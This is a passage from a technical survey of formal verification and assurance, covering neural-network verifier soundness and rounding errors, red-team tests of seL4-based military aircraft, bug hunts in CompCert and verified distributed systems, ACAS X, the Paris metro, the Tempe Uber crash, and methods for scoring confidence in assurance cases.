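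*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The researchers trained each network to mislabel certain chosen inputs by a very small margin and to label everything around them correctly. They then attacked the networks with strong search methods and kept only the counterexamples that the attacks failed to find, which left 206 in 26 small networks. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong.

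Three well-known verifiers reported false proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for nearly all the vision-transformer cases and for every case in one other network. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an outside solver, but the exact cause is unknown. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported false proofs for networks with average pooling, which replaces each block of values with its average. Both tools relied on the same library, which was written for blocks that each start where the previous one ends. When the blocks were spaced differently, the library calculated the wrong bounds without reporting an error.

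The library's developers have fixed the bug. But anyone who had compared the two verifiers on these networks would have seen them agree and might have taken this as confirmation, even though both had the same error. Knight and Leveson found that even independently written programs can share errors, and the problem is worse here because the two verifiers had some code in common.

No tool reported a false proof for the simpler networks in the benchmark. A more lasting remedy would be to require proofs that a small program can check. The organisers of VNN-COMP call this a longer-term goal. For now, a tool can score well without proving anything. SobolBox samples inputs and reports a property as true if the samples suggest that it is, a method its developer describes as unsound. In 2026, it reported 115 ACAS Xu properties as true, and the organisers marked all of these answers correct.

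### Exact arithmetic and the deployed network

Most network verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. The exact sum is 100.8, so a verifier could correctly prove that the sum is below 101, but the computer would still output 101 if it added the small numbers first.

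Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A neural network adds thousands of numbers, in an order that can depend on the processor and the software library. A verifier can widen its bounds to allow for rounding in its own calculations, but this does not cover a deployed network that does the sums differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) found that none of the verifiers tested could guarantee the behaviour of a network as deployed, even where the theory behind the verifier was sound.

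Rounding has also affected the competition. In 2025, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the main track twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples. The tolerance raised the number of answers scored as wrong from 62 to 495, because more counterexamples counted as valid and contradicted more of the reported proofs. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that is valid only with a small tolerance is not penalised, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof.

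An alternative is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing software verifiers can do this. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks. One program computes SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x rises in exact arithmetic but can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. For example, the 32-bit result is 0.9375 for x = 15 and slightly less for an x about 0.000003 higher.

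On average, the eight verifiers solved 11% of the examples and got 3% wrong. They gave no answer for the rest, so about 22% of their answers were wrong. Most of the errors were false alarms. Only PeSCo reported false proofs, ten in total. The tools did best on single layers, where they solved 42% of the examples on average. For networks trained to control simple machines, they solved 3%.

These results are for the 2024 versions of the tools, and later versions have not improved steadily. In the main test, ESBMC solved 162 examples, the most of any tool that made no errors. Its 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114. All of the researchers help develop ESBMC, though they say they did not modify it for the test.

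Network verifiers can handle millions of parameters but mostly ignore how the deployed program rounds, while software verifiers model the rounding but struggle with a few hundred neurons. Adding a safety margin for rounding to a network verifier's result can help. In the three-digit example, a proof that the exact sum is below 100.9 does not establish that the computed sum is below 101. Combined with a separate proof that rounding adds at most 0.5, it would establish that the computed sum is below 101.4, and engineers would then have to decide whether 101.4 is safe.

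### No specification for a pedestrian

Nobody can write a formal specification of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and this limits verification more than arithmetic errors do. Such a specification would have to handle umbrellas, wheelchairs, darkness and posters of people. If an engineer could write it in a form that a computer could evaluate, the computer could use it to detect pedestrians directly, and there would be little need for the network.

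Local robustness is a much weaker substitute. It relies on a person to label the original image, and it covers only that image with faint noise added. When a pedestrian takes a step, many pixels change by far more than one brightness level, so the proof no longer applies. If the network mislabels the original image, robustness means only that it gives the noisy versions the same wrong label.

The competition's object-detection benchmark has the same limitation. It uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The verifier must prove that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object after a small change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, which is a good result for a complicated network. But the proof does not cover a pedestrian whom the detector misses in the original image.

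Many engineers respond by verifying the system around the perception network. ACAS Xu and the cruise controller both receive distances and speeds instead of pixels, so their specifications are easy to write. As in the braking example, the accuracy of the measured distance is then an assumption that needs separate evidence. The approach works well where radar or a transponder supplies the distance, and less well where a camera is the only source.

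A second network can also replace the camera. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, an image generator takes a distance and four numbers representing the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. Engineers could not write such a meaningful specification in terms of pixels. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12.

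Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce images taken through a dirty lens, the proof does not apply to them. Researchers also trained this benchmark's two networks together, so the networks may share errors about what a vehicle looks like at 20 metres. A similar benchmark, for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, avoids this problem by verifying a generator together with a separate controller. Ten of the tools in the table solved at least 90% of its problems, mainly because it has only four inputs.

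NNV and n2v can also replace the proof with a statistical guarantee, using a method called conformal prediction. Suppose engineers run a distance estimator on 99 random images and note the largest error. If they then draw a new image from the same source, each of the 100 images is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance that the new error exceeds the previous maximum is at most 1%. The method requires no specification of a vehicle or knowledge of the network's internal workings, so it scales to networks of any size.

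Its weakness is that the new image must come from the same source as the old ones, a condition that snow, a new city or an attacker would break. Like ordinary testing, it also does not cover rare failures. A 1% chance of a large error may be tolerable for a single frame if the vehicle combines many frames, but consecutive frames look alike, so an error in one will often recur in the next.

### From benchmarks to fielded systems

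Researchers often adapt the benchmark problems to suit the tools. They shrank the vision transformers and replaced one of their standard components, and gave YOLO a much smaller core. A benchmark for indoor robots checks whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and vibration alone would probably move a robot's camera further. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties.

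A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or helped to propose 7 of the 24. Several organisers also entered their own tools. The code, problems and results are published, so favouritism is easy to check for. But the selection still reflects what verification researchers find interesting and feasible, which may differ from what an operator of autonomous vehicles needs.

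The benchmark from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment supplier, may be the closest to a real product. Its networks use sensor readings to estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. Because the inputs are physical measurements, engineers can write properties that matter in practice, such as the range in which the estimate should fall under given conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, and 17 of the properties were false. Collins wants such checks to help with approval by aviation authorities, whose guidance on machine learning is still developing. The 17 counterexamples are probably the most useful result for engineers, who can use them to correct a network before it enters service. The competition has no data on networks in service.

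## Verified systems under attack, under test and in service

Researchers choose the problems in verification competitions and most case studies. Evidence on how verified software copes with conditions its developers did not choose therefore comes mainly from people who have attacked it, searched it for bugs or relied on it in daily service.

### Attacks on two verified aircraft

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) paid researchers to rebuild vehicle software with formal methods, and paid a "red team" of professional security testers to attack the software before and after the rebuild. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is the managers' account. The aircraft were a small quadcopter for experiments and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

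With the original software running, the red team took control of the quadcopter in flight. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (2018) that the team also compromised the helicopter within an hour. It could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), an account from the operating-system side of the project.

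Each rebuilt aircraft had a flight computer and a mission computer, which handled communications and the camera. The mission computer ran seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of C do only what the specification allows, and then extended the result to the machine code. They also proved that in a suitably configured system, no program can read or change another's data without permission. Writing the kernel took about two person-years and proving it correct took another 11.

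This isolation lets engineers leave most of the software unverified. The camera programs ran on ordinary Linux in one compartment, and the communications code ran outside it. An attacker who took control of the Linux compartment would still have to get past the kernel to reach anything else.

Ivory, a programming language developed for the project, rules out memory errors. AGREE used assume-guarantee contracts to prove properties of the overall design. Resolute generated an assurance case from the same design model and updated it when the model changed. For the quadcopter, the researchers proved that the software discards any message without valid authentication and that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that arrives.

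| Test | Red team's access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | Six weeks with documents and source code | Serious weaknesses in both aircraft |
| Quadcopter, end of phase 1 | Six weeks with documents and source code, remote attacks only | No break-in |
| Both aircraft, end of phase 2 | As before, plus full control of the Linux compartment | No remote break-in and no escape from the compartment |
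| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Malware in the camera software and on a maintenance device | Some subsystems compromised, but no effect on safe flight |

In a phase 2 flight test, the attack destroyed the quadcopter's camera application without affecting its flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling between the old and new software. In its final report, the red team called the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack".

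Much of the software was never proved to do its job correctly. A program in Ivory can be free of memory errors and still steer the wrong way. One exception was the helicopter's geofence, a monitor that keeps it inside a set area, which the researchers proved functionally correct. The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from outside contact. They also did not verify most of the tool that assembled the final software. The argument that the separate proofs made the whole aircraft secure was informal.

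The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and did not try to prevent radio jamming. According to *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), the seL4 proofs at that time also did not cover the kernel's start-up code or rule out timing channels, which leak information through how long a program takes to do something.

HACMS also changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter had no security. The researchers added authentication, divided the software into compartments and rewrote most of it in a safer language. An unverified redesign with the same features might also have survived six weeks of attack. The tests inside the Linux compartment are better evidence for the proofs, because the attackers started on the same computer as the critical software and the kernel's isolation held, but nobody tried the same attack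 on an unverified kernel.

DARPA invited hackers to attack the quadcopter at the DEF CON security conference in August 2021, and Potomac Officers Club (2021) reports that none succeeded. DARPA's *HACMS*, a later retrospective, reports that the tools have since gone into satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. It also describes the red team as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in its compartment, but omits the assumptions about hardware and configuration on which that guarantee depends. DARPA says the US Air Force plans to use formal methods in its MQ-9 Reaper drone programme.

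### A bug hunt in a verified compiler

The red team's failure to break in gives little information about where verified software is weakest. Searches for ordinary bugs are more useful because they find enough faults to show a pattern.

A compiler translates source code into machine code, so a compiler bug can undermine a proof about the source. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program requires. In 2011, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah published a test of 11 C compilers, including CompCert. They generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and ran the results. When the outputs differed, at least one compiler was probably wrong.

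Fisher and colleagues at DARPA report that the search found 325 bugs in total. CompCert's wrong translations came from two parts that its proof assumed were correct. Six were in the front end, which first reads the C program and which CompCert's developers had not verified. One of these turned a true comparison into a false one. The other source was the model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that the processor could not represent, although the next tool in the chain rejected it.

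Random testing found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, but found some in the middle stages of all ten other compilers tested. A search for wrong translations in the latest version of CompCert used six years of processor time and found none. CompCert's developers responded to the testing by fixing the front end and extending the proof to cover more of it. The results are good evidence that the proof removed a class of bugs that conventional testing had left in the other compilers, but only for the kinds of program that the random generator could produce.

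### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. The rules they follow, called a protocol, are notoriously hard to program correctly. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research prototypes, by reading the code and testing it. They found 16:

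| System | Specification | Verification tools | Unverified layer around the proved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 |

Most of the bugs were in the thin layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Chapar's verified part, for example, assumed that the network would deliver every message exactly once, but the unverified layer sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. As a result, a user could see a reply without seeing the message it answered. Theory predicts this kind of false assumption about a system's surroundings, and a robot's surroundings are much harder to describe than a computer network.

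The bugs in the tools were fewer but potentially worse. If IronFleet's prover crashed, the program that ran it could report successful verification, even for code that asserted something false. A separate packaging error made the prover crash. None of the tool bugs was in the part that does the logical reasoning, so a small, trustworthy proof checker would not have been enough by itself. The program that reads the checker's output also has to handle a crash correctly.

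One of the two specification bugs was a check in a Chapar example program that could never fail, because it tested a condition the program had already established. The other was that IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. IronFleet's developers knew this and did not consider it a bug, but they added a comment to the code to warn users. Fonseca and colleagues counted it because most programmers would expect the guarantee.

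The researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. In one year of reports on four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and do much more. The absence of protocol bugs is still impressive after such a long search. It also suggests concentrating testing on the unverified code at the systems' edges, as the researchers' own toolkit does. That code is often only a few hundred lines long, and the toolkit can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

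### Safe advice for pilots

Regehr's and Fonseca's groups tested finished software that already had a proof, while the work on ACAS X applied proof to a system still in development. ACAS X is a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) collision-avoidance system for large aircraft, in the same family as the ACAS Xu networks used in benchmarks. *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017) reports that an independent verification team began work on ACAS X in 2013 with FAA funding.

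ACAS X takes its advice from a table of scores that covers more than 29 million regions of possible encounters, too many for a direct proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead proved when each piece of advice would be safe, then compared their results with the table. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

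For example, suppose two aircraft at the same height fly straight towards each other and the gap closes at 1,000 feet per second. The system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. In the model, the pilot has five seconds to react, and the aircraft then accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity or more until it reaches the required rate. If the pilot flies level for the full five seconds, the aircraft needs another 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The gap closes by about 10,600 feet over those 10.6 seconds, and the aircraft must still be 500 feet apart horizontally at the end. The advice is therefore safe if they start more than about 11,100 feet apart.

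The researchers proved the general version in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, using symbols instead of numbers for the parameters, so the proof still applies if the FAA changes them. They also proved a version for advice that is acceptable only because the system can correct it later with a stronger instruction or a reversal.

They then checked the table's advice for about 648 billion combinations of height, speed, distance, direction and previous advice, which took eight days on a cluster of ten machines. They called a combination a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition but other advice would have met it. They found counterexamples, along with unexpected behaviour in preventive advice such as "do not climb". Some counterexamples may be harmless, because the safety conditions are stricter than necessary. The designers also accept some loss of safety in exchange for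 fewer unnecessary alerts, since pilots may stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often.

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification. It did not cover situations between the table's entries, for which ACAS X estimates scores, and it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions. The model also assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed and that the pilot follows the system's advice. A theorem that assumes the pilot follows this advice would not cover the 2002 Überlingen accident, in which two aircraft collided after an earlier system and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

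The evidence that verification affected the design is encouraging but indirect. Jeannin and colleagues say their approach was helping to ensure the system's safety and could suggest corrections for unsafe advice. A list of the table entries that the FAA changed in response would be stronger evidence. *Semi-automated Test Case Generation for ACAS X Implementation Validation* (2019) describes tests to show, as part of an assurance argument, that an implementation matches the specification. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) modelled encounters as games in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*.

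### Lane-change software for a self-driving car

*Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) includes a 2019 industrial case study of the Lateral State Manager, a software module that decides when a car changes lanes. Selvaraj and two colleagues used Supremica to check whether the module could get stuck before finishing its task, TLA+ to model-check its behaviour over time, and SPARK, a programming language with contracts and a prover, to work at the level of program code.

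The methods were useful for different questions, and Selvaraj concludes that proving automated driving software correct requires several of them together. Building the models by hand was difficult, so he and other colleagues later used an algorithm that runs the software, observes its responses and builds a model from them. This proof of concept could help narrow the gap between model and code, although a learned model is only as complete as the behaviour the algorithm has explored.

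The thesis also covers modelling errors that lead engineers to prove a faulty controller safe. Suppose a model assumes at every step that the car has enough room to stop before the next obstacle. A controller that never brakes will soon make this assumption false. The prover ignores runs that violate an assumption, including every run that would end in a crash, so it reports the controller safe. The error is in the model, which should assume enough room only when the obstacle first appears and then require the controller to preserve it. Selvaraj and colleagues give methods for finding such errors, which a reviewer could easily miss in a longer model.

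### Driverless metros

Metro trains provide one of the longest service records for formally developed software. Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains, and engineers developed its safety-critical software with the B method. B works by refinement, like its successor Event-B, and its last refinement is detailed enough for a tool to translate into program code.

Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the B method, gave figures for the project in 2006. The engineers wrote about 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. They completed 27,800 proofs, about 8% of which needed human guidance. The developers reported finding no bugs in this software after finishing the proofs, either in testing or in service. Engineers later used the same approach for a driverless shuttle at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport.

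The record is good, but the 3/n formula limits what it can establish. Twenty trains each running 18 hours a day for eight years would accumulate about a million hours. If no dangerous software failure occurred in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, would be three per million hours, which is still 3,000 times higher than one per billion. The record alone also cannot establish that B is the reason for it, since Lille has had a driverless metro since 1983, before engineers used B on such systems.

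A metro is also a much easier setting than a street. Trains run on their own track, and line 14 has platform doors to keep passengers off it. The software has to monitor where the trains are and whether the doors are closed, both of which engineers can specify precisely, but it does not have to recognise pedestrians.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. The software labelled her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.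 Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed hard braking for one second, a delay that Uber's engineers had added to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. The safety operator had been looking at a phone and reacted too late.

The investigators did not attribute the crash to the brakes or the low-level controller, so a proof about either would have covered none of these failures. A proof that the planner avoids collisions would have had to assume that the sensing software predicts where people are going. That assumption was false for most of the 5.6 seconds, so the theorem would not have applied. A runtime monitor might have helped by detecting that the label kept changing and slowing the car until the label settled.

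The one-second delay, by contrast, was a planning rule that a verifier could have examined. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s and was 24 metres away when it recognised the danger, but it needed nearly 29 metres to stop with braking at 7 m/s². Immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 8 m/s, compared with the actual speed of about 17 m/s. Trying to prove that the car brakes immediately would have failed and exposed the delay. But Uber's engineers already knew about the delay and might have written a specification that allowed it. The earlier requirement to brake within one second of detecting an obstacle would also have allowed it, if "obstacle" means something on a collision course. If it means any detected object, the car violated the requirement, but so would any car that drives past a parked vehicle without braking.

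Other causes were outside the software. The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. A proof of the planner would not have addressed any of these problems.

### Few systems and no control groups

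All this evidence comes from a handful of systems that differ too much for their results to be pooled. None of the studies compared verified software with a similar product built for the same money by other methods. Jones (2017) raises this objection to the work of Fonseca and colleagues in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list reply. He asks which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. The objection applies equally to HACMS and the metros. The compiler study comes closest to such a comparison, since all 11 compilers faced the same kind of test, but their development costs and features differed.

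Published results probably also make verification look better than it is. Most accounts of HACMS come from the people who funded or built it, and the metro's bug record comes from its developers. A company that abandons a proof halfway through has little reason to write about it. Some successes also stay private. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists uses in cars, aerospace and defence, and notes that many other products "are not or cannot be public". The list does not include hours of operation or numbers of faults, which an engineer would need to estimate a failure rate. Fonseca and colleagues could search for bugs because they had the source code of all three systems, but independent researchers rarely get to see the source code of a metro or a military helicopter.

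## Studies of assurance cases: what the argument adds and where it fails

A model checker can prove that a warehouse robot's braking software meets its deadline, but whether the robot will hurt anyone also depends on the brakes, the floor, the sensing software and the people nearby. An assurance case combines the proof with tests, reviews and assumptions about all of these to support one claim about the robot's safety in use.

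Most of the joining steps are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Five hundred good brake tests are a strong reason to expect the next stop to be short enough, but the brakes may still fail. A proof inside the case is certain only about its model. In *Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots*, Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi (2019) therefore limit the top claim of their argument for a mobile robot to safety relative to a model, under stated assumptions about the surroundings. If engineers later replace the model with a more detailed one, a proof of refinement carries the old safety guarantees over to it. But the researchers warn that it may be hard to tell in advance when a model leaves out something essential.

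### What makes an argument good

Tim Kelly, who did much to develop GSN at York, proposed a review in four steps. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in the GSN standard. The reviewer first identifies the argument and which evidence supports which claim, then looks for structural errors such as circular reasoning or a goal with no support. The third step is to check that the wording is complete and clear enough to judge. The fourth is to decide whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion, which is the hardest step and needs the most knowledge of the system. Kelly warned that reviewers who have to find the argument in hundreds of pages may end up assessing only its presentation.

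The invented warehouse argument from the start would probably pass the first three steps. It fails the fourth because it covers only people in front of the robot, and the robot could back into someone.

John Rushby separates two questions that Kelly's last step combines: whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and how strong the evidence for the premises is. He wants the reasoning steps to be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if its subclaims are. All the doubt then lies in the premises. In the warehouse argument, engineers could repair the logic by adding the premise that the robot never moves backwards or sideways. This premise may be false, but stating it lets readers challenge it.

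Software can check some of this logic. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) attaches a formula to each claim and uses automatic solvers to check whether the subclaims imply the parent claim. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon questions whether such formality improves an argument enough to outweigh its drawbacks, partly because fewer people may be able to read it. An operator who knows that the robot sometimes rolls backwards on a ramp could correct a mistaken premise in English, but might not recognise the same mistake in a formula.

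Bloomfield and Rushby developed the deductive approach into a method called Assurance 2.0. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), reports that existing assurance cases had served traditional systems well but were "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. The method adds an active search for defeaters, which are recorded reasons for doubt. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) mentions two kinds, rebutting and undercutting. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support it.

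The engineers must answer every defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) require the finished argument to be strong enough that no credible new information would change the assessment. Nobody can check this directly, so in practice the judgment depends on how hard people have looked for defeaters and what they consider credible.

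### A defeater against a model-checking result

Bloomfield's (2025) talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* includes the defeater "Over-abstraction in model checking may conceal real defects". A more specific version could apply to the warehouse robot's argument, which includes the goal that braking always follows detection within one second.

Suppose the model checker reports that the software brakes within 0.8 seconds. In the model, the message from the sensing computer reaches the brake controller instantly, but on the robot it shares a network with camera images and may be delayed. This possible delay is an undercutting defeater because it removes the reason for believing that the robot brakes in time, without showing that it brakes late. A trial in which braking took 1.2 seconds would be a rebutting defeater, because it would contradict the goal.

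To answer the defeater, the engineers need to know the longest time the message can be delayed. If it is 0.3 seconds, braking could take 1.1 seconds and the system could miss its goal. Giving braking messages priority on the network might reduce the longest delay to 0.1 seconds. The engineers would then add this delay to the model and rerun the check, which would now give 0.9 seconds. The defeater and its answer stay in the assurance case, and a reviewer can still object, for example, that the 0.1-second limit assumes a working network card.

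Assurance 2.0 also splits the use of evidence into two steps. "The model checker found no violation in this model" is a measured claim, which reports the result. "The software always brakes in time" is the useful claim, which interprets it. To judge how well a result E supports a useful claim C, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measures such as this one, from the statistician I. J. Good:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

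The fraction compares how likely the result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose an assessor thinks software that brakes in time would pass the check 98% of the time. The assessor also thinks half of the possible causes of late braking involve the network, which the first model ignores, so software that brakes late would pass about 50% of the time. The fraction is then about 2. If the improved model would catch all but 2% of late-braking software, the fraction rises to 49, so a pass with that model is much stronger evidence that the software brakes in time.

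### Confidence as a number

Suppose a conclusion requires five claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they are dependent, the chance can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is lowest when no two claims can be false together, because the five 5% chances of being false then add up to 25%. It is highest when the claims are either all true or all false.

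Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and the sum of doubts, but no longer do so for general use, because both give lower confidence to longer arguments. With twenty claims at 95%, the product is 36%, and the sum of doubts gives a worst case of zero. A team can therefore lower its score by splitting a vague claim into precise ones. To guarantee 95% confidence in a conclusion that needs twenty claims, the assessor would need 99.75% confidence in each.

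Their new method combines confidence in subclaims differently depending on why a claim has several. If the subclaims cover separate groups of hazards, the method takes a weighted average. If they address the same concerns in different ways, confidence can rise. For example, if testing removes 80% of the concerns about a program and static analysis removes 70% of the rest, only 6% remain. The method then multiplies the result by the assessor's confidence in any conditions on which the reasoning depends, such as the completeness of the hazard list.

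Confidence in an argument is different from the reliability of a system, but Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that connects them:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk without the argument. Suppose a correct argument implies one dangerous failure per million hours, and without it the assessor would expect one per thousand hours. If the assessor is 99% confident in the argument, the estimate is about 11 failures per million hours, and roughly nine-tenths of that comes from the 1% of doubt. To reach one failure per billion hours with the same R₂, the doubt would have to be below one in a million, which seems very hard to justify for a judgement about an argument.

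Supporters of numerical estimates point out that words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the statistician David Spiegelhalter on the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also describe the opposite problem in the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on precise risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals. Even with a good calculation, somebody has to decide how much confidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to an AI system that criminals might use for cyberattacks, finds that the method leaves this decision to practitioners.

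### Counterexamples and replies

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway of NASA tested 12 published methods of calculating confidence. Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, which link uncertain claims through conditional probabilities. Six use related theories that separate disbelief in a claim from lack of evidence about it, and one uses a weighted average. Where possible, Graydon and Holloway reproduced each method's published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the answer still made sense.

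Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to nine methods. They could not test the other three because they had no suitable published example to modify. One common problem was that strong claims hid a weak one. Suppose an argument covers twenty hazards, with 95% confidence that engineers have controlled each of the first nineteen and 5% confidence that they have controlled the last. The average confidence is 90.5%, but the system could still have an uncontrolled hazard that kills someone.

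The calculated confidence could also depend on how the author divided the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nothing about the system has changed. In a third example, the assessor's confidence in a list of hazards fell from 85% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

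Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 requires a logical review first. An assessor would not accept a claim as true with only 5% confidence in it, so the argument would fail before anyone calculated an average. For the hazard list, their method gives 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and the argument fails the logical review when that confidence is 0.01%. They call the splitting example contrived because evidence from a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than evidence from the whole campaign.

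The first reply deals with the extreme cases, but assessors still face a difficult judgement about a claim held with, say, 70% confidence. If they accept that claim as true, an average can still hide its weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the product or the sum of doubts as an extra check, since a weak claim strongly affects both. Their reply about splitting depends on assessors adjusting their figures sensibly.

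An experiment by Cyra and Górski, which Graydon and Holloway describe, gives some reason to doubt that assessors would. Thirty-one master's students judged steps in short arguments on a five-point scale. When students judged the same conclusion twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. Cyra and Górski's formula differed from the students' judgements by about the same amount, which is encouraging. But the researchers used the same experiment to set the formula's parameters and to test it, and students may judge differently from safety engineers.

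Thirteen of 21 safety experts agreed that another method would lead to more accurate assessments, and the other eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway give this little weight because the experts had no data on accuracy. They want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses such numbers to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby have answered the counterexamples with better calculations but have not supplied that kind of evidence.

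### Fallacies and disagreement between reviewers

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found significant numbers of logical fallacies, with common themes. For example, it would be a fallacy to argue that the warehouse robot will never miss a person because it has never missed one in testing. Three safety cases are too few to estimate how common such errors are across industry. A system may still be safe if its safety argument contains a fallacy, but that argument gives no good reason to believe it is.

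In 2017, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reported on a year-long study for NASA of what it means for assurance cases to "work". They surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits, which makes the case for assurance arguments easier to examine. But practitioners who describe how an assurance case affected their own projects do not know how those projects would have gone without one.

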